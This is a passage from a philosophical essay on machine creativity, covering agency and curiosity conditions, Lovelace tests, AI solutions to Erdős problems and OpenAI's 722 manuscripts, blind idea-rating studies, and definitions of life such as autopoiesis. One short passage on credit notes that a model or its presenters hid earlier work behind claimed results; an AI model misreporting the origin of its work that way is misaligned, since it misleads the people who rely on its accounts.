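Reaching a conclusion about machines from the agency condition also takes further steps, which Helliwell (2024) sets out in *Creativity, Agency, and AI*. Philosophers typically take agency to be a capacity for intentional action, and intentional action seems to require mental states, which are a severe problem for machines. Helliwell thinks this argument is less clear than it appears. Some philosophers hold that a system needs only goals to count as an agent, and a chess program has a goal.

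Something can also be neither accidental nor intended. In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Brainard points out that her houseplants don't grow towards the window by accident, but don't intend to either. She uses the example to show that a machine whose products are no accident may still not be an agent. The example also weakens the spilled-paint case as an argument for agency, because the only thing wrong with the spill may be that it was an accident. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) quotes the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan's comparison of a trained network to a guitar tuned to an open chord. When someone strums the guitar, it is no accident that the notes harmonise, though the guitar intends nothing.

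Pearson and colleagues think that the agency condition relies on outdated intuitions about language. They found that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books since about 2017, and more common in online news too. They admit that some of the writers may be denying that AI is creative. The phrase can also mean AI used in creative work, so the counts are weak evidence that the intuitions have changed.

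Their proposal is better than this evidence for it. They suggest that a maker is creative if it has a stable ability to produce new and valuable things, and that an intention is just one good sign of this ability. A run of successes is another. If a black box kept producing masterpieces, they would call it creative even if it couldn't explain them. By this standard, a chess program that regularly finds good new moves is creative, but the spilled paint isn't. A possible counterexample is Ted, a teenager Brainard invents, who makes one original and funny video and never creates anything again. Pearson and colleagues could reply that Ted was able to make another but didn't.

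### Curiosity

Brainard starts from Gaut's principle that a creator cannot know in advance both precisely what she will make and precisely how. Brainard imagines two carpenters building dollhouses. One follows an elaborate plan from a book, while the other starts with a vague idea, tries things out and makes changes as she goes. Both houses are beautiful, but only the carpenter without a plan is creative. Brainard argues that this carpenter works partly out of curiosity about what she can make, and that creativity always requires some such curiosity.

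She then argues that the chatbots of summer 2023 were not curious, because they pursued nothing until someone gave them a task, and what they learned did not matter to them. She also cites ChatGPT's statement that it has no preferences. That statement is poor evidence, since ChatGPT's developers trained it how to describe itself.

The best objection is that some people have created things for other reasons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Gaut points to Paul MacCready, who developed a prize-winning human-powered aircraft in 1977 because he needed money to pay his debts. Gaut also cites a historian's view that Polish codebreakers broke the German Enigma code before the French did because they were more afraid of invasion. Gaut was attacking a different claim, that creativity is a virtue people must exercise for its own sake, and Brainard could answer that MacCready still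 had to want to know what would fly. But if wanting to know something in order to win a prize counts as curiosity, it is hard to deny curiosity to a chess program, which gathers information about millions of positions in order to win. If it doesn't count, MacCready may not have been creative either.

Engineers have also built machines that seek out new things without a prize. In *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton describe *Curious Whispers*, a project in which simple robots play tunes to one another. Each robot seeks tunes that are neither too similar to those it has heard nor too different, and makes its own if the others play none. Whether this is curiosity depends on the definition. *A shared novelty-seeking basis for creativity and curiosity* lists several that psychologists have used. One is a motivation to explore uncertain environments,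 which the robots arguably have. Another, Daniel Berlyne's, is discomfort at lacking information, which nothing suggests the robots feel. Brainard would presumably add that the tunes do not matter to the robots, in which case the main question is whether anything can matter to a machine.

### Judging one's own work

Gaut says a creative agent needs "flair", which includes a purpose, an understanding of the field, judgement in applying its rules and the ability to evaluate the work along the way. Monroe Beardsley, an American philosopher of art, made evaluation central to his account, in which an artist accepts or rejects each new idea after seeing how it fits with what is already in the work.

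The spilled paint shows why evaluation matters. Suppose the person who knocked it over notices that the resulting picture is good and decides to keep it. The spill was an accident, but the decision was deliberate, so there now seems to be a little creativity involved. Brainard gives the example of a muralist's drop cloth that looks like a Pollock, though nobody chose the splashes or decided when there were enough of them.

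Mechanical judging, however, seems to satisfy the condition. A chess program scores millions of positions and rejects nearly all the moves it considers, so it evaluates its work far more often than any artist does. Gaut nevertheless denies that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played creatively. It surveyed the possible moves and picked the one with the highest expected value. His principle about not knowing in advance does not explain this verdict, because nobody had told Deep Blue which moves to play. Brainard adds a condition that does explain it: a creative process cannot follow a formula. But AlphaZero learned its own way of evaluating positions, so it is less natural to say that it follows a formula.

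A stronger objection is that a machine may not judge its work by the standard we use. Brainard borrows an example from the philosopher Susan Wolf, in which El Greco's astigmatism prevents him from seeing his figures as elongated. He would still have painted them intentionally, but Wolf thinks it would be a mistake to judge him by what we see in them. Brainard applies this to a sonnet about cheese by ChatGPT, which cannot taste or enjoy cheese. The objection is weaker against a chess program, because a winning move is valuable for winning, which is what the program evaluates. The program still deserves no credit for any beauty people find in the move.

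Another of Brainard's reasons is now out of date. GPT-4, the language model behind the most advanced version of ChatGPT in 2023, did not store steps of reasoning or go back over an answer unless a user prompted it to. Newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer, and sometimes correct themselves as they go. Brainard did limit her verdict to the models available when she wrote.

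### Natural selection as a maker without a mind

The wing is the hardest case for the agency condition. Copying errors produced small differences between animals, most of them useless or harmful, and the animals with useful ones left more offspring. Over many generations, this produced a wing, which was new and clearly valuable to its owner, without relying on one enormous stroke of luck. Boden and Rudolf Arnheim have both called natural phenomena creative, and the philosophers Adrian Currie and Derek Turner argue that evolution can be creative.

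Some psychologists think people create in much the same way. Paul and Stokes describe Donald Campbell and Dean Simonton's theory that creative thinking requires partly blind variation followed by selection of what works. If the theory is right, Lobachevsky's thinking differs from natural selection mainly because the selection happened in his head rather than across a population.

Gaut replies that if producing new and valuable things were enough for creativity, oysters that make pearls and movements of rock that make diamonds would be creative. A defender of natural selection can point out that oysters and rocks make the same sort of thing again and again, while selection has made wings, eyes and immune systems. That difference is real and doesn't depend on agency. People who believe God designed nature can avoid the dispute, because they can call the wing creative and still credit it to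 an agent.

Natural selection seems to fit the proposal by Pearson and colleagues well, and they mention its long record of success. But they also require the ability to be goal-directed, and elsewhere they describe evolution as blind. If "goal-directed" means only "not random", natural selection qualifies, but so may a cloud, which follows physical laws and can produce an endless variety of new snowflakes. If it means having an aim, neither natural selection nor a cloud qualifies.

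Nothing in natural selection wants the wing, as defenders of the agency condition can rightly insist, but that does not make the wing less new, less useful or more of a fluke. The agency condition adds the requirement that somebody was trying to make something, and people who call evolution creative think the word can apply without that.

| Condition | Snowflake | Evolved wing | Chess program's novelty | Spilled paint |
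|---|---|---|---|---|
| New and valuable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surprising | Hardly, since people expect each one to differ | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Made by an agent, intentionally | No | No | Only if having a goal is enough | No |
| Made partly from curiosity | No | No | Only if gathering information to win is enough | No |
| Judged by its maker | No | No, though selection removed the failures | Yes, by whether it wins | Only if the person decided to keep it |
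| Made by a repeatable ability | Yes, unless the ability needs an aim | Yes, unless the ability needs an aim | Yes | No |

### The two Lovelace tests

In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci tried to replace these disputes with a test, which they called the Lovelace Test after Lovelace's remark about originating. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) states the original test's three conditions. The machine must produce some output. It must do so by processes that it can repeat, so a hardware fault doesn't count. And its designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, must be unable to explain how it produced the output.

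Riedl reports the criticism that no machine can pass the test, because anyone with the resources to build a machine could also explain what it did, given enough time. A machine that learns would fail too, because its designer could work out what data it needed to produce the output.

Whether this criticism succeeds depends on what counts as an explanation. If retracing every calculation is enough, the designers of any working computer can explain everything it does, and no computer can pass the test. If the designers must understand why the calculations led to a particular result, large language models pass easily, with bad poems as well as good ones, because their designers often can't explain either. A machine could also stop passing years later, without having changed, because somebody finally understood it. The test therefore measures the designers' understanding. If neuroscientists one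 day explained how Picasso's brain produced *Guernica*, few people would conclude that he had not been creative.

In Riedl's own version, Lovelace 2.0, a human evaluator asks the machine for a type of work and sets constraints in ordinary language. Riedl's example is a love story in which aliens kidnap the boy and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The evaluator judges only whether the work meets the constraints, not whether anyone can explain it. A referee who knows the field can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average person.

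To compare machines, each evaluator starts with one constraint, uses one more in each round and stops when the machine first fails. With k evaluators, the score is

score = (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ) / k

where each n is the round in which the machine failed that evaluator. If three evaluators stop at rounds 4, 6 and 8, the score is 6. Riedl calls this the mean number of challenges passed, but the machine passed only 3, 5 and 7, so the mean is really 5. The slip does not affect how machines rank. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, repeats the formula and complains that the test needs a massive amount of human work.

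The test has no pass mark, because an evaluator can always add another constraint. In 2014 no story-writing program could meet such constraints, but chatbots can now write a story about aliens and a talking cat in seconds. The test doesn't directly measure whether a work is new, though Riedl expects evaluators to choose constraints odd enough to force novelty. A machine that does well shows that it can carry out complicated orders, and Lovelace had already said that a machine could do whatever we know how to order it to do. But the machine also has to fill in whatever the order leaves open, which is nearly all of a story.

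### Where life comes in

Neither the conditions in the table nor the two Lovelace tests explicitly require a thing to be alive. Agency and curiosity may require a mind, and many people believe that only living things have minds, but that belief is not one of the conditions. Brainard denies that the chatbots she discusses are creative, but she sees no obvious reason why an artificial system could not do what a human brain does. Someone who accepts all her conditions can therefore still deny that life is required.

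Guckelsberger and colleagues come closer to making life a condition. They imagine questioning *The Painting Fool*, Colton's portrait-painting program, which takes its mood from newspaper articles. If asked why it painted a gloomy portrait, it would honestly have to answer that it did so because of an article it had read, and that it read the article because its programmer had instructed it to. They conclude that to be creative in its own right, a machine must have its own goals. They find this idea in Lovelace's word "pretensions", which they take to mean motives, though in her day having no pretensions to something usually meant making no claim to it. They think a system's own goals come from the need to keep itself in existence, as a living thing's do. But they hope to build artificial agents with this need, so they require a creative machine to be like living things in this respect and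 don't say it must be alive.

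## Machine discoveries and works judged by those requirements

It is easier to tell whether a product is new and valuable than whether its maker was curious or had goals of its own. Mathematics is a good place to start, because nobody has published the answer to an open problem, and a computer can check a proof written in enough detail.

People can be wrong about which problems are open, though. In October 2025 a manager at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of unanswered questions when he died in 1996. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misinterpretation". "Open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions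 in papers he had missed, which was useful but not a discovery.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Much better evidence came in September 2026, when the research organisation Epoch AI launched a test of 68 Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Bloom chose them from the 652 still open on his site. He wanted the hardest and most interesting ones, and included a problem only if a person who solved it could expect to publish the solution in a high-level journal.

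To solve a problem, a model has to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The checker rejects proofs of anything but the exact statement on the list. The models worked without human guidance or internet access, though they had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

Five models each got one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none.

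Epoch AI also gave GPT-6 Astra many more attempts, with bigger budgets and different settings. Counting all of these, it solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the fixed-budget run.

| Problem | Result | Counted in the fixed-budget run | Successes in all attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on sets with distinct sums | Disproved | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
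| 74, on nearly two-colourable graphs | Disproved | Yes | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126, on prime factors of sums | Proved | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture | Proved | No | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571, on graphs that avoid a pattern | Proved | No | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The model disproved problem 1 during the fixed-budget run. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch AI metered the run at an older model's lower prices. At the real prices, the disproof cost $405, which was over the limit, so Epoch AI did not count it.

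The extra attempts show that the model can sometimes do more than its 3% score suggests, but all 172 attempts that Epoch AI completed on 56 of the other problems failed. The score also understates what the models can do in ordinary mathematical prose, because a model may find an argument but be unable to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier machine disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. The disproof took 18 pages in prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean.

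Two of the five answers went against what Erdős had expected. Problem 1, which he called "perhaps my first serious problem", dates from 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best previous construction got the fraction down to about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra proved that the fraction can be made arbitrarily small, given enough numbers.

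### A proof about parties

The Erdős–Sós conjecture, which Erdős and Vera Sós proposed in 1962, has a proof short enough to follow here. The conjecture is about graphs, which are points joined by lines. We can think of the points as guests at a party and draw a line between any two who know each other. A tree is a pattern of acquaintance that connects everyone in it without forming a closed loop. Four people can form two kinds of tree: a chain, or one person who knows the other three.

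The conjecture says that if more than (k − 2)n/2 pairs among n guests know each other, then every tree on k people occurs somewhere at the party. Those k people may also have other acquaintances among themselves. For trees on four people, it is enough to have more acquainted pairs than guests. This threshold can't be lowered, because if the guests came in groups of three and each knew only the other two in their group, there would be exactly as many acquainted pairs as guests, but no four guests would be connected.

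We can easily show that twice as many pairs are enough. Suppose we repeatedly send home anyone who knows k − 2 or fewer of the guests still present. Each departure removes at most k − 2 pairs, so if there were more than (k − 2)n pairs at the start, some guests must remain, and each of them knows at least k − 1 others. We can then build the tree one person at a time, since whoever needs a new neighbour always knows somebody who isn't in it yet. With only half as many pairs, the remaining guests may know too few people for us to finish the tree this way.

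GPT-6 Astra's proof lines the guests up in every possible order and counts, so it doesn't have to find a good place to start. One person in the tree serves as its root. In each line-up, an acquaintance of the front guest who stands in place j is "wasted" if the first j guests do not contain a copy of the tree with the front guest as its root. The proof depends on the fact that a line-up has, on average, at most k − 2 wasted acquaintances.

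The conjecture follows quickly from this. If m pairs know each other, the front guest has 2m/n acquaintances on average, because each pair counts once for each of its members. When m is more than (k − 2)n/2, this average is more than k − 2. So in some line-up an acquaintance is not wasted, and the tree must be there. In totals instead of averages, the inequality is

2m(n − 1)! ≤ C + (k − 2)n!

where n! is the number of line-ups and C counts the acquaintances who are not wasted. If the tree is nowhere at the party, C is 0, and m cannot be more than (k − 2)n/2.

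The bound of k − 2 still needs a proof. For a tree of two people the bound is obvious, because any acquaintance completes the tree and nobody is wasted. One can then work up to larger trees in two ways.

First, suppose the root has only one neighbour in the tree. Remove the root and make that neighbour the root of the smaller tree that remains. Take a line-up with Ann at the front and a wasted acquaintance, Bob, in place j, and swap them. The smaller tree, with Bob as its root, cannot fit into the first j − 1 places, because adding Ann would complete the full tree and Bob would not have been wasted. So either the smaller tree does not fit into the first j places, in which case Ann is wasted for it, or it fits for the first time at place j. The smaller tree has k − 1 people, so the first case happens at most k − 3 times per line-up on average. The second happens at most once per line-up, so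 the average total is at most k − 2.

If the root has several neighbours, we cut the tree at the root into two smaller trees that share only that person. They have a and b people, so a + b = k + 1. We go down the line until the first tree fits, then look for the second among the front guest and the people further back. A wasted acquaintance must come before the first tree fits, be the person in the place where it first fits, or come later and be wasted for the second tree. On average there are at most a − 2 of the first kind, one of the second and b − 2 of the third, for a total of k − 2. To get the bound of b − 2, we take everyone from the second place through the place where the first tree fitted and move them to the back of the line in reverse order. This gives the second tree an ordinary line-up, and we can still recover the original one.

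Counting over all possible orders is an old technique in combinatorics, and swapping two people in a line is an ordinary step. But for more than sixty years, people had not thought to count this particular thing. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to known methods can solve a famous problem, and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. The proof is clearly new and valuable by the standard definition. It is harder to say whether it goes beyond combining old ideas, but the same is true of many admired proofs by people.

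Erdős and Sós posed the problem, and Bloom judged it worth including in the test. The model wrote the proof, and it could check its attempts in Lean before submitting one. It therefore evaluated its own work at least as a chess program does, by a test of success that someone else had chosen. There is no evidence that it noticed the proof was elegant.

The model also seems able to find more than one way to solve a problem. Its six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, and its four proofs of problem 126 also contained three, though Adamczewski and Bloom offer these counts only as first impressions. If the counts are correct, the solutions are unlikely to be a single lucky accident.

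### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published far more results at once, from a model it had not released. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), there were 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so if each family counts as one problem, it reported results on roughly one in eleven. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

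Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of its test's 68 problems as solved by 29 October, whether by people or machines, and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release. This count is not a score under the $300 limit, so comparing it with GPT-6 Astra's two does not show how much better the new model is.

The most celebrated manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a function connected with prime numbers lie on a single line. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a region that narrows the further up one looks, and the manuscript contains a claimed proof that excludes them from a strip of constant width. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who thought that a person who did this would receive "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics.

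People seem to have given the model little help with most of the results. OpenAI told Dent (2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*) that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. But the zeta-function result is a weaker example of unaided work than its fame suggests, because it did not follow the usual procedure and, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports, people edited its write-up to make it easier to read.

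OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, none of which had a Lean proof. A sign error had ruined an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

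Most of the results had no Lean proof either. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported Lean proofs for 127 of the solved problems at release, about a third. By late November, Infobae put the figure at about 42% of the main results. OpenAI had promised to add more proofs, which may explain the rise, though the two counts may not cover quite the same things.

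Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Even with a Lean proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and decide whether the result matters.

Opinions about the value of the results vary widely. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. The Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas thought the release began a new era. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a colleague of its author tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems, and said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin".

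These judgements do not conflict, because a proof can be correct and important and still be almost unreadable. But mathematicians usually value a proof for explaining why something is true and suggesting what to try next, and a proof nobody understands loses much of that value. Before this release, 28 Fields Medal winners had warned that using open problems to test models could close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions.

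It is also unclear whether people set all the problems. Some are so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspect the model thought of them, rather than anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked.

If the suspicion is right, it matters a good deal for originality, because a model that found good questions would be doing a part of mathematics that people did for it in the Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their test measures solving problems, not finding them, and they cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder for him than proving it. The suspicion is still unconfirmed, though, and a model can produce many questions without being able to tell which are worth asking.

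### Who should get the credit

A result can be new even if most of its ideas came from someone else. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results by GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each solved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one. OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the problems for at least a decade, but experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it.

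This shows that the last step was shorter than it looked, and that the model or the people presenting its work had hidden the earlier steps. A human author who did the same would still have contributed something new, but would deserve less credit than the paper implied.

Another dispute concerns private work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that the unreleased model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. A literature search can't settle such a dispute because it can't show what reached the model, and only the company has the full record.

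In a similar case from biology, Reuters reported the same month that Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. According to *The New York Times*, a group in Copenhagen says it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

If the Copenhagen group is right, somebody already knew of the system, though it may not have been widely known. Claude could still have added something, such as a connection that the group had missed. Finding out would require comparing what the group told Claude with what Claude produced. This is a more practical version of the old question of what people put into a machine, and a record of the conversations could answer much of it.

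### When people rate ideas without knowing the source

Disputes over credit are hard to settle because each case has its own history. Controlled studies avoid some of this difficulty by collecting many products and hiding who made them.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared research ideas from people and a language model. They asked 49 researchers who work on language technology to write one proposal each, and had a language model generate proposals on the same topics. A model rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style so that the writing would not reveal their source. Then 79 researchers reviewed them blind. On a scale from 1 to 10, the human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty and the machine ideas 5.64.

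An idea that looks good as a proposal may not work in practice, however. In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers recruited 43 experts to carry out ideas from the two groups, without letting them choose which. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on a project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell further for the machine ideas than for the human ones. The machine ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

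The first study had therefore measured how new and exciting an idea sounded to an expert reading a proposal, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the idea is good. Both studies used models that are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The gap between a proposal and its results is still a good reason to distrust ratings of untested ideas, whether a person or a machine came up with them.

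The Erdős proofs avoid this problem because a proof has no later stage at which it might fail. Blind review can also help with mathematics. In the second round of First Proof, a project Adamczewski and Bloom describe, the organisers gave four AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved but never published. Thirty referees reviewed the 39 submissions double-blind, judging novelty and clarity as well as correctness. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

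### Unrelated words and similar stories

Psychologists often test creativity with tasks that have many possible answers, which they call divergent thinking. In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026), Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared several language models with about 100,000 people. One of the tasks was to name ten nouns as different from one another as possible. A computer scores seven of the words by comparing every pair:

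score = 100 × (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂₁) / 21

Each d is the distance in meaning between two words, which the computer estimates from how people use them in a large body of text. "Cat" and "dog" are close, while "cat" and "algebra" are far apart.

GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, but the better-scoring half of the people averaged higher than any of the models, and the most creative tenth were further ahead. This is reasonable evidence that the models of the time could beat a typical person at the task but not the best people. It is much weaker evidence about creativity, because the score measures how far apart the words are in meaning, not whether they are useful. A program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary would probably do well too.

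Even when a machine's help improves each work, it may make the works more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). They asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, while others could get one idea, or up to five, from GPT-4. Six hundred readers rated the stories. Stories by people who could get up to five ideas scored about 8% higher for novelty than stories by people working alone, and the least creative writers gained most. But the stories written with machine ideas were more similar to one another.

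Both findings can be true because a reader who sees one story cannot tell how many others resemble it. If a hundred writers ask the same model for a plot about the sea, each may get a plot they would not have thought of, but many of those plots may be nearly identical. Similarly, of the 4,000 research ideas Si and colleagues generated on each topic, only about 200 were not duplicates.

Machines do not have to produce similar works. Several models, or one model with more varied instructions, might give writers more variety, and GPT-6 Astra found different proofs when it tried a problem again. People who attend the same writing course may also produce similar stories, so sameness is not a sign that the maker is a machine. But sameness does limit what we can conclude from high ratings for individual works, because a source of ideas that looks very original to each user may add rather little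 to what a whole society produces.

### Why blind ratings cannot reveal an agent

Blind rating is valuable because people judge work by its author. The mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt said he would probably have deleted some of OpenAI's manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Readers may also rate a poem lower once they learn that a machine wrote it. Hiding the author removes these prejudices, so raters who know the field can judge whether a work seems new and good to them.

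But hiding the author also hides everything that distinguishes an agent from something else that makes the same product. If a person and a program submit identical proofs, blind raters have no basis for scoring them differently, so the score cannot depend on whether the maker intended anything, was curious or was alive. The Erdős–Sós proof would be just as short and correct if it had been produced by accident.

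A high score rules out luck, since spilled ink doesn't write proofs, but that isn't enough to show agency, even indirectly. A thing can be neither accidental nor intended, like the growth of Brainard's houseplants towards the window.

Ratings and four proofs of problem 126 in four attempts are more useful to someone who, like Pearson and colleagues, asks only for a repeatable ability.

Anyone who asks for more than this has to examine how the maker worked. Epoch AI has published full transcripts for some of its own solved problems, including the model's reasoning and the code it ran. OpenAI released summaries of the reasoning for only ten of its results. A transcript can show whether a model tried several approaches, dropped the bad ones and changed its plan, but it cannot by itself show that the model cared about the answer, because a model can learn from human writing to sound as if it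 did.

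## What being alive means, and the argument from needs

Some philosophers think that only living things can care about anything, so no machine could care about an answer, even if it sounds as though it does. If they are right, and if original work requires a maker who cares about something, then a thing must be alive to exceed its programming. But "alive" has several meanings, and by some of them people built living machines long ago.

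Biologists have no agreed definition of life. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, lists the properties that people usually mention: self-organisation, emergence, autonomy, growth, development, reproduction, adaptation, responsiveness and metabolism. Many biologists would add evolution, but evolution happens to populations over generations, so a definition based on it fits a single lion poorly. Reproduction has a similar problem, since a sterile mule is alive but will never reproduce. The argument about caring depends mainly on metabolism, because a thing that has to feed itself seems to need something.

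### Three senses of metabolism

Boden distinguishes three senses of "metabolism", each stricter than the one before. In the loosest sense, a thing metabolises if it depends on energy to exist and persist. Tom Ray, a tropical botanist, created computer creatures that meet this condition, since they cease to exist without power. They are strings of code that copy themselves, compete for memory and evolve. Some became shorter by losing their copying instructions and using those of other strings. Ray regards them as new forms of life, and this sense of metabolism gives no reason to disagree.

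A stricter sense also requires that each individual have its own limited supply of energy, which it uses up in whatever it does, and that it die when it can get no more. Around 1950 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built two small robots, Elmer and Elsie, that wandered the floor and sometimes stopped to recharge their batteries. They would count as alive in this sense, but a simulated animal would not, because its energy level is only a number in a computer's memory.

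Biologists use a stricter definition still, because they want to explain how a living body forms and stays in repair. For them, a thing metabolises if it uses matter and energy to build and maintain its own body, as well as to move about. It has to make new molecules, store spare energy and get rid of waste. Elmer and Elsie had batteries but never made or repaired their own parts, so they don't metabolise in this sense. Neither do the norns, the inhabitants of a 1990s computer game called *Creatures*, because their chemistry is only simulated. It includes 255 substances, but as Boden points out, norns contain no actual glucose. The game's main designer nevertheless thought of them as primitive forms of life.

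Boden concludes that nothing that exists only inside a computer can be alive. She would accept an artificial creature as alive if it had a real chemistry of its own, perhaps even one not based on carbon.

### How a cell makes itself

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed a related idea, autopoiesis, which means self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually produces its own parts. These parts keep the network going and form the boundary that separates the system from its surroundings. Maturana and Varela held that a physical system is alive if and only if it is autopoietic.

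The standard example is a single cell, which Jaeger (2023) describes in three stages in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. The cell takes in nutrients and uses them to make large molecules, including proteins and fatty molecules called lipids. A new protein is a chain that must fold into the right shape to work, and it folds properly only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. Proteins in the membrane around the cell maintain that composition by controlling what enters and leaves. But the membrane consists of lipids and folded proteins, which the cell had to make. Making the parts therefore depends on the fluid, which depends on the membrane, which depends on making the parts.

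Jaeger describes this circle in terms of constraints. A constraint limits how a process can unfold, as a pipe limits where water can flow. In a cell, enzymes constrain chemical reactions and membranes constrain the movement of molecules. A system has closure of constraints if each of its constraints depends on others in the system and helps to produce at least one other. The plumbing in a house doesn't have closure, because its pipes don't produce other pipes.

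The circle is closed only in this sense, because a cell always needs matter and energy from outside. Its parts are also always breaking down, so it is precarious, meaning that it ceases to exist if it stops maintaining itself. A stone, by contrast, can last a thousand years without doing anything. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) quotes a definition of precariousness by the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo and the philosopher Evan Thompson, in which each process in the network would stop or run down without the support of the others, so the system constantly has to "buy time".

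Some seeds and spores survive for centuries in ice, which makes it harder to say what being alive requires. Boden thinks a frozen spore might stop metabolising altogether and still not be dead, provided it could start again. Maturana and Varela allow no such interruption, because they hold that a living system dies when it loses its autopoiesis.

A computer can imitate the way a cell keeps producing its own parts. In 1977 Milan Zeleny published a program in which simulated particles move on a grid. When a catalyst meets two particles of raw material, it turns them into a link. Links join into chains, and a chain can close to form a membrane around the catalyst. Raw material can pass through the membrane but catalysts and loose links cannot, so new links keep forming inside and can repair any break. Neither Zeleny nor Maturana and Varela considered this a living thing, because nothing in the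 physical world was producing itself. But Maturana and Varela thought that people could in principle design a living system, and might already have made one without realising it.

### A flame, a virus, a robot and a xenobot

A candle flame shows why needing energy is not enough for life. The flame's heat melts the wax, which rises up the wick and burns, so the flame helps to keep itself going and goes out if this process stops. But it didn't make the wick, and it doesn't build a boundary around itself. It also can't move towards more fuel when the wax runs low, whereas a bacterium can swim towards sugar.

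A virus reproduces and evolves, but it relies on a cell to make its parts. Outside a cell, it is a particle that doesn't have to do anything to persist, though it may decay. It therefore fails all three of Boden's tests unless the infected cell counts as part of the virus.

Robots are harder to classify. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a solar-powered robot that moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if the power fails. When it detects a fault in its left leg, it orders a new part, checks that it is compatible, ejects the old one and installs the replacement. It has three processors, so two can keep running while it replaces the third. It also monitors its plastic shell for cracks. Schwitzgebel thinks this robot would be minimally autopoietic and sees no obstacle in principle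 to building it with ordinary engineering.

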